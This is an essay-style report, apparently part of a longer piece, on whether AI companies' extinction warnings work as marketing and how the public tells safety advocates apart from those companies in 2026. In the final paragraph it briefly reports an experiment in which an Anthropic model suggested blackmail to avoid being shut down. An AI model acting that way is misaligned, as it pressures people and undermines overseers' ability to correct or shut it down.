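Alexander describes two versions of this complaint. One is that companies call AI dangerous to make it seem capable, since an AI that could kill everyone must also be able to run an office. The other is that they talk about extinction to distract people from nearer problems, such as plagiarism and water use. In *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) makes a related argument from the left, that technology chiefs benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies.

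Altman, a competitor, has made the complaint too. Amodei repeated his warning about a "serious employment crisis" just as Anthropic unveiled a model it considered too powerful for general release, and Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*.

The best evidence for the complaint is in Anthropic's own filing with the US financial regulator before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Mint reports that the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model, Claude, helps build the next. This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and Amodei has warned the public about it. In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs FLI, accuses Anthropic of boasting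 to investors about something it warns could cause extinction.

Anthropic presented AI's ability to improve itself to one audience as a danger and to another as an advantage. The warning could still be sincere, because a company could believe that such AI is both very profitable and very dangerous. Tegmark himself assumes in his complaint that the danger is real.

Altman's record supports Alexander's point about timing. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded OpenAI at the end of that year, so he had no AI company to advertise when he wrote the post. But the same belief might have helped him later, when he needed investors and staff.

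If the warnings are advertising, they have also done the industry serious harm. In August 2026 Altman said that the industry had spent years discussing extinction and lost jobs without explaining the benefits well. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* notes that many people took this as a criticism of Anthropic. But Altman can't easily tell how much of the public's fear comes from warnings and how much comes from people's own experience of AI.

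### What airlines learned about the word "safety"

Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that a company that advertises its safety makes the whole industry look dangerous. According to the historian Richard Popp, by the 1930s American airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements that showed mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because they might make people think of a crash.

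Pan Am broke with this habit in the 1980s and advertised its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that the bombing finally persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe".

Gioino thinks Anthropic is repeating Pan Am's mistake. One of Anthropic's television advertisements showed a burning house, a crowd being scanned by facial recognition and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Engineers and corporate buyers may see a careful company, but she suggests that everyone else is likely to remember the tombstones and connect them with AI companies, including Anthropic.

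The argument fits the inclusion/exclusion model. Anthropic wants a contrast effect, in which it looks good beside reckless competitors. But people who see AI companies as one group may think worse of them all, as the Mannheim students trusted politicians in general less after being reminded of the scandal.

The airline history only shows that advertisers believed this happens, and they may never have measured whether the word "safety" put passengers off. Pan Am's case is also ambiguous, because a safety campaign would look terrible after a bombing even if it had reassured people until then. Amodei disagrees with the diagnosis and attributes the public's negative view of AI to the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. Neither he nor Gioino offers evidence that could settle the disagreement.

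Even if Gioino is right about the companies, the consequences for independent advocates could be good or bad. An advertisement that makes AI look dangerous supports the advocates' message. But if people first saw that message in an advertisement, they may think the next person who repeats it is selling something.

### The complaint that advocates feed hostility

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. He had reportedly written online about extinction risk and posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI.

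OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, connected the attack with the dark view of humanity held by "the Doomers" and said that spreading such ideas has consequences. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the attack "the logical outcome" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two prominent advocates, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. NonZero Newsletter quotes both men. Sacks more broadly blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI.

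Altman was more even-handed. In a post the next day, he asked people on both sides to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (quoted in Muir, 2026, *Why is everyone trying to kill Sam Altman*).

PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Robert Wright, who writes the NonZero Newsletter, replied that if anyone is to be blamed, Silicon Valley should get some of the blame. Platformer observed that Altman and other company leaders had themselves used existential language for a decade. If talk of extinction can push someone to violence, it presumably can do so whether it comes from safety advocates or company leaders.

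Some of the most violent rhetoric may not have come from advocates. Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz linked an X account called "John Doomer" to Build American AI, the sister organisation of an industry-backed political committee. According to Obsolete, the account had replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before the attack. Readers who thought the account belonged to a real advocate would have blamed advocates for a post by an opponent.

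Real advocates have also given their opponents material to use against them. CAIS hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the wording. CAIS evidently acted early because it thought one colleague's language could damage its own reputation.

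A single attack can't show how often warnings lead to violence. Transformer notes that decades of climate activism, much of it about threats to human survival, have not led to attacks on the scale one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. It is also unclear whether the public blamed advocates for the attack. Many of the social media comments Transformer quotes cheered the attacker, which suggests that at least those commenters were angry at Altman. The people who publicly blamed advocates were mostly company executives, officials and established opponents of the movement.

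### Do Altman and Amodei discredit the cause?

Some people in the AI safety community fear that its two best-known voices represent it badly. The forum thread *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* argues that ordinary people "smell a rat" when either man mentions the subject, because both say AI might kill everyone and then keep building it. According to the thread, when an independent advocate repeats the warning, listeners take her for "one of them". This is one person's opinion, based on impressions of how outsiders react.

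The author claimed that safety advocates often want to "supercharge" OpenAI and Anthropic to beat China. One commenter in the thread objected that they had never heard an advocate say so. The author then narrowed the claim, saying that the public hears about extinction mainly from company chiefs who conspicuously don't say "shut it down". Another commenter found the discussion too black and white, because a person can oppose a ban on new data centres without cheering for the companies. The author replied that people are right to distrust anyone who believes AI might kill everyone but doesn't want to stop it.

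Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. She believes an independent scientist would give a warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% if it weren't. The warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing it should raise her estimate from 10% to 25% (the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9). She also believes a company chief would give the same warning whether or not the danger were real, because it is good for business, so his warning should leave her estimate at 10%.

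A self-interested warning is therefore useless to her, but harmless by itself. She is harmed if she assumes that the scientist has the same motives as the chief, because then the scientist's warning also leaves her at 10%. The thread's author claims that many people make this assumption, but nobody in the thread has evidence of how many do.

Experts in the field had worried about its closeness to companies well before 2026. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, a researcher interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the field had made. Common answers included that it had been too insular and that its support for the leading companies had encouraged them to race. Daniel Filan, one of the experts, said that if people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Richard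 Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, said that outsiders can hardly tell sincere motives from a desire for power when both lead to the same actions.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, makes a similar distinction in the Inquirer. He denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but sees a real risk that many are "too cozy" with them and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. If they are, some distrust of advocates would be a response to their own conduct, and publicly distancing themselves further from Amodei wouldn't be enough to address it.

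### Who grouped advocates with companies in 2026?

Several events between September and December tested whether people distinguish independent advocates from the companies. The first was Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing AI progress enough for safety to keep up. Altman and Musk agreed with him. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that train large models, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" and said the labs should shut down if AI experiments had become unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

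Commentators on the right and the left were suspicious of the companies' role. In a column also published by The Patriot Post as *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), Erickson told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended to "form a cartel". Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was a fool to say that AI needed no regulation, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers in the bank-scandal experiment similarly wanted stricter rules even after reading about regulatory capture.

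Later in September, leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord, in which they promised to "self-police". The accord matters for the reputation of outside assessors, though it is little evidence of how people see campaigners. If a company chooses and pays the assessors who check its models, they will have the kind of financial dependence that led the NHS to refuse GambleAware's money.

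In October someone leaked a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Zvi Mowshowitz, a well-known commentator on AI risk, attacked both its terms and the decision to circulate it, though safety advocates would have been expected to welcome the bill if they were working for Anthropic. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply of Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, that the draft translated proposals the company had already published and didn't include everything it would like to see in law.

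Advocates made their clearest break with Anthropic on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading. At least 80 people signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using "safety branding" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. CAIS organised the statement, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026). One of its charges is that in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally.

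The signatories included leaders of FLI, PauseAI, the British group ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Johnston also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. This mixture made the statement hard to mistake for the work of one faction. The statement also gave the public a simple reason to distinguish many of the best-known advocates from the best-known safety-minded company.

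News reporters noticed the separation. Constantin, The National and Mint all presented the signatories as Anthropic's opponents. Writers hostile to the safety movement reacted in different ways:

- The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* recognised that "doomers" had split into supporters of Anthropic and people who wanted to stop the race. It condemned both, because both would give a central authority power over AI.
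- Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, published a week after the share sale, linked Anthropic to a network of advocacy groups, think tanks and media projects through their donors. Wilcox even suspected Coxon, who had just left the company with a public warning, because a communications firm had sought interviews for him.
- Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) called the AI safety industry "a creature of Amodei and his associates", less than two weeks after much of it had denounced his company.

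Hot Air wrongly describes a movement that formed around Amodei when he left OpenAI, since MIRI is far older than Anthropic. As Transformer recounts, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought extinction risk to a wide audience and helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

Shortly before the column appeared, Amodei had published a second essay, which proposed that government agencies, or outside organisations they license, run mandatory tests of AI models, and that the government be able to block dangerous ones. Hot Air predicted that Anthropic's friends would run the tests, so it saw the regulator as captured by the industry before the regulator even existed. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority seems to have inherited distrust from an accident that happened before it was created, and an American AI regulator could also start out distrusted.

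These three writers also dislike AI regulation, and their opinion of the advocates may follow from that. This would resemble the associationist account of trust, in which people's feelings about a technology shape their trust in those who oversee it. The Dossier's argument is a good example, since its author knew that the signatories opposed Anthropic and distrusted them anyway. Advocates who distanced themselves further from the company still wouldn't win over a reader who objects to their goals.

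### Audiences and allies

While these writers treated advocates as part of the industry, anger at the industry also brought advocates new audiences. ControlAI's own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A video it paid another creator to make received 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science channel SciShow received 1.8 million. FLI has funded 30 projects to produce AI safety material and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

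These viewers came for creators they already knew, so the figures don't measure trust in ControlAI. Hank Green, who presents SciShow, said he took many points of view seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us. Paying creators also exposes advocates to familiar complaints like that of the investor Marc Andreessen, who has dismissed efforts to communicate AI risks as "propaganda" funded by "dark money". Industry groups pay influencers too. Build American AI's campaign offered some of them $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China.

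Advocates have also found political allies who would normally oppose each other. Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Senator Bernie Sanders all endorsed a declaration on AI policy, as did labour unions and a conservative think tank. Ben Cumming, head of communications at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called this the only issue on which they were "fighting for the same thing". The declaration's aims included keeping people in charge of AI and holding companies accountable.

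Anger at AI companies seems to have helped the advocates, since a voter who distrusts Altman may welcome anyone who wants to restrain him. In October 2026, Altman told Politico that he differed from "stricter" AI safety people because he thought the world should "accept some bad things happening". Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) collected furious replies from the left. The commentators attacked Altman and demanded regulation, but they neither praised the stricter safety people nor accused them of colluding with him.

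The new allies may not share the advocates' main fear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The test predates the breaches of 2026, and most Americans have since told pollsters they are concerned about a threat to humanity's existence. But people can be concerned about extinction and still be more willing to act on something that affects their daily lives more directly. The study compared messages rather than speakers, so it doesn't show whom people would believe.

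Advocates disagree about whether to build a popular movement on those more immediate concerns. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks the advocates' main assets are the credibility of experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. A broad coalition might also win laws on data centres and child safety and drop the issue of extinction altogether. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever organises voters will decide what the law contains. Transformer adds that extinction is already at the bottom of the public's concerns about AI, so the advocates may need a coalition to get it discussed at all.

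The two strategies rely on different kinds of trust. Leicht wants politicians to keep trusting experts' ability. McCoy wants voters to feel that someone is on their side, which is closer to trust in good intentions. Most people outside San Francisco and Washington have no opinion of the movement yet. Akshyae Singh, who trains creators to make videos about AI safety, says their usual response is "Who are you guys?"

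Creators who want a large audience also have a reason to exaggerate. Drew Spartz made a YouTube video about an experiment in which an Anthropic model suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a reference to a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views. Sacks had accused Anthropic of choosing the most sensational version of a legitimate concern. Viewers who feel misled by a video's title could make the same accusation against an advocate, even if they have never heard of Anthropic.
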